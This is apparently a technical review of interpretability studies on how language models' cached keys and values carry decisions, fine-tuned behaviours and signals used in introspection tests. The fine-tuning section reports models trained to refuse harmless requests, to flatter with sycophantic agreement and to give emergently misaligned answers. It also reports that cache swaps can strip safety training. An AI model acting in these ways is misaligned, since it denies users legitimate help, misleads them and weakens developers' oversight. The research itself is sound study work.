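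The result also depends on the task. Qwen2.5-7B was still right 77.8 per cent of the time when it had to answer the same type of question without writing any steps, so it can evidently do much of this arithmetic internally, even if it relies on the written results when they are there. Kudo and colleagues also discuss work by Kyle Cox, who could predict a model's final answer from its internal vectors before it began to reason. This worked for sports questions, which a model may be able to answer from general knowledge, but much less well for a logical deduction task. An answer is therefore more likely to depend on earlier hidden states when the model could have given it without the steps.

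### Why editing the text is not enough

A simpler experiment would change the written "B = 5" to "B = 6" and check whether the model answers 7. Other researchers have used such edits to judge whether written reasoning is faithful. But if the answer stays at 6, the model may have worked it out while reading the question, gone back to B = 2 + 3 and redone the addition, or detected that the steps no longer agree.

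An answer of 7 is also ambiguous. The model recomputes everything that follows any edit to a transcript, so we can't tell whether the final step used the digit directly or something the model computed from it along the way.

To separate the effect of the text from that of the hidden state, an experiment would need a donor and recipient with the same written steps but different questions. For instance, the donor's question could say B = 2 + 4, while the researcher forces the model to write "B = 5" and makes the other steps match the recipient's. If copying the donor's vectors at that "5" moved the answer towards 7, the vectors must have carried a result that the text didn't show. If the answer stayed at 6, the model would probably be relying on the written digit. Kudo and colleagues' experiment doesn't make this comparison, because their donors had different written steps as well as different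 questions.

### Reasoning steps without words

In latent reasoning, a model produces vectors instead of written steps, so there is no text to edit. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) examined a small three-layer transformer that they trained with CODI. A teacher version learns to write out the steps, and a student version learns to reach a similar internal state after producing six vectors and before giving its answer.

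The model starts with the first input, multiplies it by the next, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. It repeats this with the result and each further input. With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

Liang and Pan changed the second input and then restored vectors from the clean run. Restoring the vector at the marker that opens the reasoning brought accuracy back to 100 per cent at the best layer. Recovery was about 80 per cent at the first of the six reasoning positions, about 70 per cent at the second, and 0 at later ones. When they changed the last input instead, restoring the vector at any of the six positions had no effect, but restoring the vector where the model gives its answer produced full recovery. The model evidently works out the intermediate result in the reasoning vectors,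 reads the last input directly, and combines the two at the end.

The intermediate result was decodable at all six positions, including the later ones where patching had zero effect. In another test, the researchers stopped the answer position from attending to any of the reasoning positions or their markers, and accuracy fell to 3.8 per cent. Restoring access to just one of the first four positions brought back most of the accuracy, so the third and fourth positions can supply the result even though patching them one at a time changed nothing. The model most likely stores several copies of the result, and the unpatched copies still held the wrong one.

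With three rounds of multiplication, the model formed both intermediate results. With four or more, Liang and Pan could usually decode only the last one or two, and giving the model up to 20 reasoning vectors did not reliably recover the others. They attribute this to the task, which discards information. For example, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so many different earlier results lead to the same next one. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge earlier results like this. The chance that five inputs in a row all keep earlier results distinct is about 1 per cent.

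When the model divides by a prime number such as 41, no input merges earlier results, and the answer usually depends on the whole sequence. In this case, accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate result could no longer be decoded. Liang and Pan found the same contrast when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary rules for moving between a fixed set of states. On long sequences, the last intermediate result could still be decoded when some rules merged states, but not when none did.

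## What a language model's cached context carries

Language-model agents need long instructions and records at every turn. The systems that run them save the KV cache between turns so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. If one word of that text changes, the cached entries for every later token are out of date, because the model computed them while it could attend to the old word.

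Recomputing all of those entries is slow, so it is tempting to refresh only the keys and values of the word that changed. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, a study from the company Pine AI, examined why this often fails. (Prefill is the pass in which a model reads its prompt and fills the cache, before it writes anything.)

### Four versions of one cache

Suppose a rule permits an agent to cancel only pending orders. The model reads the rule and an order with the status "pending". The status then changes to "shipped", so the right decision changes from "cancel" to "deny". Li compared four versions of the cache at the point of decision.

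| Cache | Entries for the status | Entries for later tokens | Decision | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | pending | computed from "pending" | cancel | 0 |
| Only the status refreshed | shipped | computed from "pending" | cancel | about 0 |
| Later tokens recomputed too | shipped | computed from "shipped" | deny | 1 |
| Clean reading of the new text | shipped | computed from "shipped" | deny | 1 |

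Recovery is the normalised effect from the T-maze example, with the stale cache at 0 and the clean one at 1. The third row had to be 1 because tokens before the status can't attend to it, so recomputing everything from the status onwards produces a clean cache. The finding is in the second row, where refreshing only the changed field on Llama-3.1-8B gave a recovery of −0.028.

The T-maze agent's cue posed the same problem, since later positions could hold the cue in their own keys and values. But the low score doesn't show what the later tokens hold. It may be a copy of the word "pending", or it may be "cancel", which the model could have worked out as it read.

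### A copied word or a finished decision

To separate these possibilities, Li kept the field the same and changed the rule. In these prompts, a customer asks for a refund, and the rule tells the agent to escalate the request if the customer's account role is X and to pay the refund otherwise. The customer is a verified administrator in both runs, but X is "verified administrator" in one and "suspended user" in the other, so a one-token difference reverses the right decision.

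Copying all the entries after X from one run to the other carried over the whole decision in three models (recoveries of 0.998 to 1.009), while copying only X's own entries carried over none of it (−0.007 to 0.007). Li concludes that the later tokens store the decision.

The customer's role never changed, so this result rules out the idea that the later entries matter only as copies of that role. But the later tokens could also have copied X, leaving the model to compare X with the role when it makes its decision.

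Another of Li's experiments is better evidence for a stored decision. Li averaged the activations at a later token over prompts where escalating was right, and subtracted the average over prompts where it was wrong. Escalating is right whenever the role and X match, and Li balanced the roles between the two groups, so neither word alone could produce the difference. Li also computed the direction from scenarios other than the one being tested. Transferring this direction between runs moved Llama's decision 0.22 to 0.23 of the way, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. The effect was smaller in Gemma-2-9B (0.10) and Mistral-7B (0.07) and close to zero in Qwen3-8B. These models therefore seem to store something like a finished decision, though a single shared direction explains only a modest part of the effect.

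### How many tokens hold it

Li also ranked the later positions by how much each shifted the decision when copied alone, then copied the top eight together. This recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision in the two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, while copying eight random later positions recovered at most 0.035. In a typical prompt of about 958 tokens, the positions with the largest effects were the punctuation at the end of the rule and parts of the instruction just before the decision.

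The results are less clear in Gemma and Mistral. The top eight positions recovered about 0.95, but eight random positions recovered 0.48 in Gemma and 0.53 in Mistral, so the decision can't be stored only in a few special tokens. Li tested these two models on a cancel-or-deny task instead of the refund task, so the difference may come from the task rather than the models. Mistral also made some use of the field itself, since refreshing only the field recovered 0.137.

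Li also left the field and everything before it intact but replaced the later entries with those from a run that reached the opposite decision. The models followed the false entries, with recoveries of 0.98 to 1.02. This mostly repeats the test with the refreshed status, in which the later entries also determined the decision despite a conflicting field. The new finding is that replacing only the top eight positions reversed the decision in most cases.

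Li's summary that the field drives less than 1 per cent of the decision applies only when the model has to derive the decision. When the question nearly repeated the field's wording, refreshing the field alone recovered between 0.25 and 0.63. In Llama-3.1-70B, refreshing a fact in a block of user memory recovered 0.55.

### Copying clean entries and recomputing them

In *Contiguity, Not Importance*, Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026) tested whether reprocessing only the few tokens that matter is enough to repair the cached context, as the eight-token result might suggest. They used models from three families. In their task, a record lists a person's alias as A, and a table just below it gives one value for A and another for B. They changed the alias to B and asked for the person's value. They always refreshed the alias itself, so the methods they compared differed only in which later positions were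 repaired.

Copying clean entries into eight cache positions, chosen by their effect in a transplant, recovered 92% to 97% of the preference for the new answer. Recomputing the same eight positions inside the stale cache recovered 21% in Llama and about 1% in Qwen and Mistral.

A copied entry carries everything the clean run had computed by that point, while a recomputed entry is computed from neighbours that are still stale. Suppose the alias affects token 5, token 5 affects token 9, and only token 9 affects the answer. Copying a clean token 9 is then enough, but recomputing token 9 alone uses the old token 5 and produces the old result. Recomputing 32 consecutive tokens after the alias recovered 0.94 to 1.01, because this rebuilt the chain in order. With the table 250 tokens further on, the same window recovered at most 0.09.

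Li's transplant is therefore evidence about where clean information can change the decision, but not about which tokens the model would have to reprocess. Li reports that recomputing a few chosen tokens worked in some models but not in others. Mao and colleagues found that most of the effect in their task came from content words, and that recomputing the nearest structural tokens, such as delimiters, recovered only 0.01 to 0.13. Punctuation may be an important store of information in Li's prompts but not in general.

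### When the model can reason before deciding

All of Li's results so far come from models that had to decide immediately. When Qwen3-8B could reason in writing first, refreshing the field alone recovered the decision completely, whereas the same edit recovered nothing without the reasoning. In one recorded run, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning after the edit, compared with 249 from a clean cache.

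According to Li, this happens because the model rereads the field while reasoning and works out the decision again from the new value. The cache holds both an old conclusion and the record needed to derive a new one, and the form of the answer determines which the model uses. Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic models similarly did much of their addition only when writing the result. Anyone who claims that a model "has already decided" by the end of the prompt should therefore specify whether the model could reason afterwards.

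A simpler repair is to keep the old cache unchanged and append a line with the new value. On eight of Li's tasks, the model then made the right decision every time, even without written reasoning. Telling it to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate worked less well than stating the new value.

Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, found appended corrections much less dependable. The test used questions combining two facts that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly from the corrected text and incorrectly from the old text. When a realistic correction was appended to the old cache, the model used the correction on only about a third of the questions. When the correction named the question it applied to, the model used it on over nine-tenths of them, but adopted false corrections almost as readily. Li's added line named the exact field that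 the rule depended on, which may be why it worked so well.

### Entries that survive their source

Some systems save space by dropping parts of the cache. Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, asked whether information from a dropped passage survives in the entries that remain. In their example, one event states that register S is online, and a later one states only "M mirrors S". After the model reads both, the researchers remove the first event's entries and ask the model for the state of M.

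The experiment used pairs of runs that differed only in the removed event. Among the pairs in which Qwen3-8B's answer changed, the answers followed the removed value in 99 and its opposite in none. The visible text was identical within each pair, so the information must have come through the cache. However, the model didn't always use it. In a repeat with 256 pairs, the removed value changed the answer in 131.

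After the researchers removed the source, Qwen3-8B's accuracy depended on the wording of the later event. The model answered correctly 94 per cent of the time when a flag "was made consistent with" an earlier result, but 52 per cent of the time, about chance, when it "was written from" that result. A probe could recover the state from the later event's entries with at least 99 per cent accuracy under all 16 wordings, so the entries always held the information and the wording affected whether the model used it. The model's answers also fell towards chance when the state had four or eight possible values instead of two, and it never recovered a three-digit number.

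This matters for privacy. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) reports that when a system reused a saved passage's cache, its answer could occasionally include a name that had appeared only before that passage. The paper therefore changed how it generated its caches.

### Hiding an old record or rebuilding the cache

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem in *Positions Are Not Facts*, where information from an old record is still useful. They compared two ways of removing a record. Masking blocks attention to the record's entries but leaves later entries unchanged. Recomputation also rebuilds the later entries without the record.

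In one example, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A hypothetical update then makes Stanton the creator. The creator's current employer is now Pixar, but the correct answer to a question about the earlier records is still Dark Horse. After the researchers remove the old record about the creator, "Dark Horse Comics" remains in the text, but nothing visible links it to Abe Sapien.

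The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 600 such cases. The researchers kept every token at its original position, so the two methods differ only in whether they rebuild the later entries.

| Model | Current fact, masked | Current fact, rebuilt | Earlier fact, masked | Earlier fact, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3 | 93.7 | 74.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.3 | 69.7 | 80.2 | 60.3 |
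| Qwen3-32B | 84.2 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 44.8 |

Rebuilding lowered accuracy on the earlier fact by 20 to 41 percentage points. Moving the existing entries closer together without recomputing their contents changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so the loss must come from the change in contents. The later entries had kept a link between the character and the old creator that was no longer in the remaining text. That link could also mislead the models about the current fact, which is probably why rebuilding improved their answers about it, clearly so in the two Qwen models.

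Even masking can remove too much. In another task, a record gives a duration of 12 hours, and a later one changes the number to 18, with an instruction to keep the earlier unit. Masking the whole first record strengthened the preference for the new answer over the old one in all eight models. But six of them gave fewer complete answers, because they got the unit wrong or didn't stop after answering. When the researchers masked only the old number, every model answered all 60 questions correctly.

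In seven of the eight models, the whole-record mask lowered the average log-probability of the right answer, but it lowered that of the old answer more. Measuring only the preference between 18 hours and 12 hours would have made the mask look successful, since that preference can grow just because the old answer has become less likely.

### The same text with a different cache

In most of these experiments, the two runs processed different text. An edit inside the model can produce different caches for the same text, as in Huang and Liu's *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026). They asked Qwen3-4B to pick a whole number from 1 to 30. It normally answered 17, but it answered 15 when they changed the activation of one neuron in layer 29 just before the answer.

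Both answers begin with the digit 1, and Huang and Liu stopped the edit before the model processed that digit. The model therefore processed the same "1" with no edit active in both runs, but produced different second digits. The difference could only have come from the cache, specifically the keys and values at one position in layers 30 to 35.

They measured the choice by the log-probability of 7 minus that of 5, which was +0.390 without the edit and −0.030 with it. Swapping all the affected entries exchanged the two outcomes exactly, as it had to. Swapping only those in layers 32 and 33 produced about 68 per cent of the change, more than either of the other two pairs of layers they tested. The values in those two layers accounted for about 54 per cent of the total change and the keys for about 14 per cent. Most of this effect therefore came from what the later token retrieved rather than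 from how strongly it attended to the edited position.

The same partial swap changed the answer in only one direction. Putting the edited entries for layers 32 and 33 into the normal run lowered the score from +0.390 to +0.104, and the model still answered 17. Putting the normal entries into the edited run raised the score from −0.030 to +0.257, which changed the answer from 15 back to 17. The two shifts are almost equal in size, but the edited run started much closer to the score at which the answer changes.

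Huang and Liu chose this prompt because its answer had changed. The typical gap between 17 and 15 across their 18 prompts was about 50 times as large. On a held-out prompt, the edit still shifted the score from 10.93 to 10.57, but every answer stayed at 17. The experiment shows in detail how a cache can carry a small change past an identical word, but it provides little evidence of how often such a change alters what a model writes.

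### Steering by a single edit to the cache

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, used edits to stored entries to influence a whole reply. They built prompts with worked examples that either included the reasoning or gave only the answers. At the last prompt token, they took the average difference between the two kinds of prompt in each layer's keys (S_K) and values (S_V). On a new question, they let the model read the prompt and then changed the cache once:

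K′ = K + c_K·S_K

V′ = V + c_V·S_V

The constants c_K and c_V set the strength. Unlike the activations that ordinary steering changes, the cached entries are already final, so one layer's edit doesn't alter the stored entries of another. Later tokens that read the edited entries do carry the effect into their own, however. (The next section turns to models that answer questions about an earlier turn in which researchers had steered them.)

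The method often led small models to reason in more explicit steps, but its effect on accuracy was small. When the models always wrote the most likely token, scores rose in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, no gain reached one percentage point, and two of the six models did worse. With randomly sampled answers, scores rose in only 14 of 24 combinations. The researchers had also tuned the strength of the intervention for each model and benchmark.

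Editing more of the cache can make the text worse. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, copied caches between two personas of one model. Replacing the cache only at layers 9 to 20 moved both the internal activations and the style of the text towards the other persona. Replacing it at every layer matched the activations more closely but made the text more repetitive. The donor cache also contained the other persona's words, which may have caused part of the change in style. When the text was the same in both runs, the change in activations remained.

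### Swapping caches between a base model and its fine-tuned version

Fine-tuning trains an existing model on a narrower set of examples. The fine-tuned model may behave differently because it processes the prompt differently, or because it chooses its words differently while writing. In the equations at the start of this report, the first is a change in the memory h and the second is a change in the policy π. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, separated the two by having one version of a model write its answer from the other version's cache.

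They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, and fine-tuned each one on 12 tasks. They used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The tasks fall into three groups:

- Conventions: always answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only a number.
- Dispositions: agreeing with false claims (sycophancy), and emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice about one subject leads to harmful answers on others. Three tasks used medical, financial and sporting advice.
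- Capabilities: converting shipping records to a house format, parsing sentences into labelled trees, and transcribing written Georgian and Hungarian into phonetic symbols.

Loos and Eberle swapped caches between the base model and the fine-tuned model in both directions. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's cache tests whether the cache is sufficient for the new behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether the behaviour needs the altered cache. In each direction, they swapped the entries for the whole prompt except its last token, the whole prompt, or the whole prompt plus each answer token as soon as the model had written it. Larger swaps generally had larger effects.

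For German, lower case, refusal, misalignment and sycophancy, the fine-tuned cache was largely sufficient and the fine-tuned model mostly relied on it. Step-by-step reasoning followed the same pattern in the Qwen models. In Llama, the fine-tuned cache also produced that reasoning in the base model, which already reasoned this way fairly often, but the fine-tuned model kept reasoning step by step without the fine-tuned cache, so either the cache or the weights were enough. For the four capabilities, the cache was mostly insufficient and the fine-tuned model usually didn't need it. Misalignment in the Qwen models needed both the fine-tuned cache and the fine-tuned weights when the swap left out the last prompt token.

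Some of the effects in these categories were partial. With the fine-tuned cache, the base Qwen2.5 wrote entirely in lower case only about 48 per cent of the time. Most of the misaligned behaviour learned from training on medical advice transferred, but it was rare even in the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers in 7.2 per cent of cases, compared with 4.8 per cent for the base model with the fullest swap and none for the base model with its own cache.

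Some capabilities were also exceptions. The phonetic tasks transferred in part, and the fullest swap hurt the fine-tuned models' parsing and record conversion. In the parsing task, 17 to 41 per cent of answers broke down into endless repetition. The parsing failure is weak evidence that parsing depends on the cache, because part of it came from general disruption.

### Why German transfers and parsing doesn't

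The base model can already write German, so the cache only has to prompt it to do so. The base model wasn't trained on the parsing task's labels or the house format's codes, which appear only in the fine-tuning data. Loos and Eberle compare the altered cache to learned steering that activates an existing ability. This reading is plausible, but we can't tell from their tasks whether the division would hold for a new convention that the base model couldn't follow.

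The division is not a limit on what a cache can hold. Loos and Eberle point to other work in which researchers trained cache entries directly and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to put these capabilities in the cache.

For German, the cache may matter mainly at the start, because the first few German words also make the model more likely to continue in German, as with the French story in the state-steering experiment. Removing the fine-tuned prompt cache after the first sentence would test this.

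Caches can also work across larger differences between models. Zhou and colleagues let models read caches from closely related models. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on current facts fell from 84.2 to 76.2 per cent with its base version's cache, while Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 72.5 to 82.9 per cent with Qwen3.6-27B's cache. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) also found a gain when an updated version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash read its predecessor's cache, though retrieval became less accurate as the text got longer. So reusing another model's cache isn't always harmful, but neither model's usual score predicts the result.

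### The tokens that matter most

To find where in the prompt the fine-tuned behaviour arises, Loos and Eberle extended the swap one token at a time. They measured how far the recipient's next-token probabilities were from those of each unedited model, using an average Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree:

proximity = D_base / (D_base + D_fine-tuned)

The score is 0 if the recipient predicts exactly like the base model and 1 if it predicts exactly like the fine-tuned one. For example, hypothetical divergences of 0.3 from the base model and 0.1 from the fine-tuned one would give a score of 0.75.

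The score rose in jumps. In Qwen2.5, several behaviours moved sharply towards the fine-tuned model within the system prompt, the standing instruction before the user's message, at formatting tokens and at the model's own name. Adding the user's message usually changed little. The formatting tokens between that message and the answer, especially the last one, then produced another jump, which was largest for the dispositions. That explains why leaving out a single token could change misalignment so much.

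These tokens are the same in every training example, while the user's message changes. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can therefore write a behaviour into them. They cite a supporting earlier experiment in which keeping the keys and values at such positions close to the base model's during training reduced unwanted generalisation. But later tokens may also attend heavily to these positions in any model, which would make edits there effective regardless of what the training examples had in common. Varying the formatting during training would help test their explanation.

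The score can change because the recipient moves away from both models, and it comes from answers the donor had already written. Loos and Eberle therefore rely on freely generated answers instead to judge whether a behaviour has transferred.

Loos and Eberle tested the same idea in Qwen3.5, whose memory is largely recurrent. Of its 32 attention layers, 24 keep a fixed-size recurrent state and a short record of recent inputs instead of separate keys and values for every token. In these layers, the researchers copied the state as it stood after the last swapped token, and the recipient continued from there. The behaviours transferred much as they did in the other two models. A fixed-size state can evidently take part in such a transfer, but the swap also included the keys and values in the other eight layers, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of memory carried the behaviour.

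Nearly all of the shift in Qwen3.5's conventions and dispositions came at the last few formatting tokens. When the base model had the fine-tuned memory up to the end of the user's message, its proximity score was still only 0.02 to 0.17. Whatever the fine-tuned model had stored by then was not enough, and its weights had to process the formatting tokens as well. (Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests, so there was no earlier set of fixed instructions to carry the behaviour.)

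### How training changes the result

Whether a behaviour depends on the cache can vary with the learning rate used in fine-tuning, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Loos and Eberle repeated the German task on Qwen2.5 at different learning rates. With LoRA, the fine-tuned model's cache made the base model answer in German 78 to 97 per cent of the time at every rate from 0.000001 to 0.0002. The effect of the opposite swap depended strongly on the rate. With the base model's cache, the fine-tuned model stopped answering in German at rates up to 0.00001, the rate in the main experiments, but it still used German in 64 per cent of answers at 0.0001 and 86 per cent at 0.0002.

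Stronger training thus gave the model a second way to produce German, through its weights while writing. If the main experiments had used a higher learning rate, German would have been classified with the behaviours for which either the cache or the weights alone are enough. The number of trainable values in the LoRA matrices also mattered, but only at higher learning rates. The capabilities changed less, and even at a learning rate of 0.0001, the fine-tuned cache never produced correct parsing or record conversion in the base model.

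Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, followed almost the same curve for German as LoRA did at a learning rate 7.7 times as high. At the learning rate used in the main experiments, a fully fine-tuned model given the base model's cache still answered in German about 60 per cent of the time. At three times that rate, most of the behaviour had moved from the cache to the weights. The fine-tuned model answered in German 97 per cent of the time with the base model's cache, while the base model did so only 21 per cent of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache.

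For misalignment, by contrast, neither the altered prompt cache nor the altered weights had much effect alone. The fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models gave misaligned answers 5 to 8 per cent of the time. The rate was at most 1 per cent when the base models used the fine-tuned models' cache, and at most 2 per cent when the fine-tuned models used the base models' cache. Loos and Eberle suggest that running a fine-tuned model on a base model's cache could reduce such unintended behaviour, but they warn that the same swap can remove safety training that developers want to keep.

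## Asking a model about a past state that was altered

Researchers can keep a conversation's text the same, change only the model's cached activations, and ask the model about its own past. Suppose a model has just answered "bread" and the user asks whether it meant to say that. The model could use the text of the conversation to estimate whether "bread" was a likely answer. Or it could use what it had computed before answering, including any sign of the word it was about to produce. In an ordinary conversation, both methods would give much the same reply, because the cached activations are computed from the text.

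Changing the text can't separate these routes, because the model recomputes its cache from the new words and both routes change together. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models can tell their own earlier output from inserted or edited text better than chance, but that they may rely on surface clues such as style, formatting or whether the task succeeded. To find out whether the reply depends on earlier activations, a researcher has to keep the text the same and change the activations the model computed from it.

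### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran such a test on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. The user showed the model an ordinary sentence, such as one about a ticking clock, and asked what word it thought of. Lindsey then inserted a random word as the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. The user next asked whether the model had meant to say that word or if it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

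Lindsey then used concept injection, which adds a steering vector for a known concept to the model's activations. For "bread", the vector is

v = activations before the reply to "Tell me about bread" − average for 100 other words

Lindsey injected the vector only at the tokens of the clock sentence, before the planted answer. The words of the conversation stayed the same, but the models more often accepted "bread" as the answer they had intended. In one example, Opus 4.1 also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

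Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of sentence and planted word at each layer and injection strength, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply disowned the word. Injection significantly reduced the share of Opus 4.1's replies that did so, but only within a certain range of layers. Many of the other models also showed some effect, but Opus 4 and 4.1 showed larger reductions. This comparison uses each model's best layer and strength, which tends to overstate effects measured on so few pairs. However, Lindsey measured each reduction against the stricter of two baselines: no injection and injection of an unrelated concept.

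Injecting the concept after the planted answer, at the tokens of the user's question, did not have a similar effect, so the concept has to be present before the answer. Lindsey also tested whether the models could still repeat the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

These controls don't show what the model compares the planted word with. An injected "bread" may resemble an intention to say "bread". It may also make the clock sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looks like a sensible response. A model could make this false association and still repeat the sentence perfectly.

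The layer where injection works best is also evidence against the simplest reading. In a separate experiment, Lindsey used the same opening request but let the model answer. Opus 4.1 was best able to name the injected concept and still repeat the sentence when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In the prefill experiment, injection at that layer was ineffective, and the effect peaked slightly past halfway. So an injection that made the model say "bread" did not make it accept a planted "bread" as its own. Since an injection changes the cache only in the layers above it, the model's later check probably reads entries from the middle layers, which may not yet reflect the word it would have chosen.

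### Changing the cached request after the answer

Lindsey's injection also changed the cache entries for the planted answer, because the model read that answer with the altered sentence already in its cache. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, avoided this in Llama-3.1-70B by changing the cache after the answer was complete. They wrote pairs of requests with the same number of tokens. For example, one request asks the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and the other asks it to describe haggis. The model answers, then reports whether someone else wrote the start of its answer.

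When the researchers planted "Haggis is" after the open request, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99, across five subjects, that the answer was prefilled. They then replaced the cached keys and values for the open request with those from the request for haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth.

In the reverse test, the model answered the open request freely, and the researchers then swapped in the entries for the specific request. The model wrongly reported a prefill in all eight subjects they tried, although the best moment for the swap varied. In both directions, even a swap made after the answer could change the verdict, so the model must work out at least part of the verdict when it makes its report.

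The verdict also doesn't seem to come from a general sense that the words were unexpected. Asvin G. and Lindsey had found directions in the activations that track how surprising each token is and how uncertain the model is about the next one. The part of the swap along these directions had no effect on the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect.

The swapped entries, which they describe as the model's stored intention, also record what the user wanted, because the donor had read a request for haggis. A model that only compared its answer with the cached request would give the same verdicts. The swap is strong evidence that the model reads those entries when it reports on its answer, but weaker evidence that what it reads there is an intention.

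### Steering only the first turn

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether someone has injected a concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected an injection and named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one. But in the trials with an injection, it continued while the model wrote its answer, so it altered the model's present computation as well as its memory.

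In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered only a model's memory. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers. While the model processed the first user message and a preset reply, they added a steering vector in layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector and asked in a second message whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. They started the answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

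The injection raised this probability from 0.2 to only 0.3 per cent, averaged over nine concepts. When the first message also included a text that explained how a transformer can access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability of "yes" was 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one.

The model could not have inferred the injection from odd things it had written, because the researchers fixed all the text in advance. The vector was also no longer active during the question, so the effect must have come through the cached entries for the first turn. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so disturbing those entries was not enough by itself.

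Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked unrelated questions after the injection. The probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers and by at most 8.0 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. But it moved by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, it moved more on these questions than on the one about injection, so the effect was not always specific to questions about the model's own state.

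The wording greatly affected accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy as the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing scores 50 per cent. With the explanatory text, accuracy was 70 per cent when they told the model the truth about the intervention, and 84 per cent when they falsely said they had fine-tuned its weights and asked whether it detected this. A "yes" is therefore poor evidence that the model has identified what the researchers did to it.

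The same explanatory text had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. A score below 50 per cent means that the model was less likely to answer "yes" after an injection than without one.

### Whether injection simply makes "yes" more likely

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that a general shift towards "yes" fully explained the apparent detections in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no". In the setting with the strongest effect, an injection raised this difference by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked factual questions whose answer is "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

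The same model did much better when "yes" was not an option. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was. At the best setting, it chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. A general push towards "yes" would not help it pick the right sentence. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that three open models could locate the injection more often than chance. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers put the concept's word into the text instead of injecting the concept.

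A related objection is that injection makes a model less certain of any answer. If the model starts with a firm "no", greater uncertainty will look like a move towards "yes". The online essay *Introspection or entropy?* reports this pattern in tests of 14 open models. On average, injection shifted answers about injected thoughts no more than it shifted answers to factual questions, although some models showed large differences in one direction or the other. When the question named a particular concept, injecting a different concept had about the same effect as injecting the named one.

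The essay also points out that probabilities can hide a general shift. This matters for the control questions in *Latent Introspection*. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the raw score difference is

score difference = log(P(yes) / P(no))

A rise from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent increases this difference by about 4.4. If a factual question starts with a 0.001 per cent probability of "yes", the same increase would raise that probability to only about 0.08 per cent. The obvious-answer controls could therefore show almost no change even if the injection increased the difference equally for every question.

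Other results in the study are better evidence against a general shift. Without the explanatory text, the same injection raised the score difference by only about 0.4, so its effect can't be the same under every prompt. When the first message included a poetic text instead, the injection lowered the probability of "yes" from 47 per cent. A constant push towards "yes" would have raised it, and a loss of certainty should have changed it little, since 47 per cent is close to an even split. Reporting raw score differences for the control questions would help show how much of the 39.9 per cent is specific to the question about injection.

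### Noticing a disturbance without identifying it

A model may detect an injection without correctly identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of usable answers. It named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it guessed "apple" about three-quarters of the time, regardless of the injected concept.

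Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the steering at the end of the question, before Qwen began its answer. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Continued steering had evidently helped put the concept's name into the answer. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

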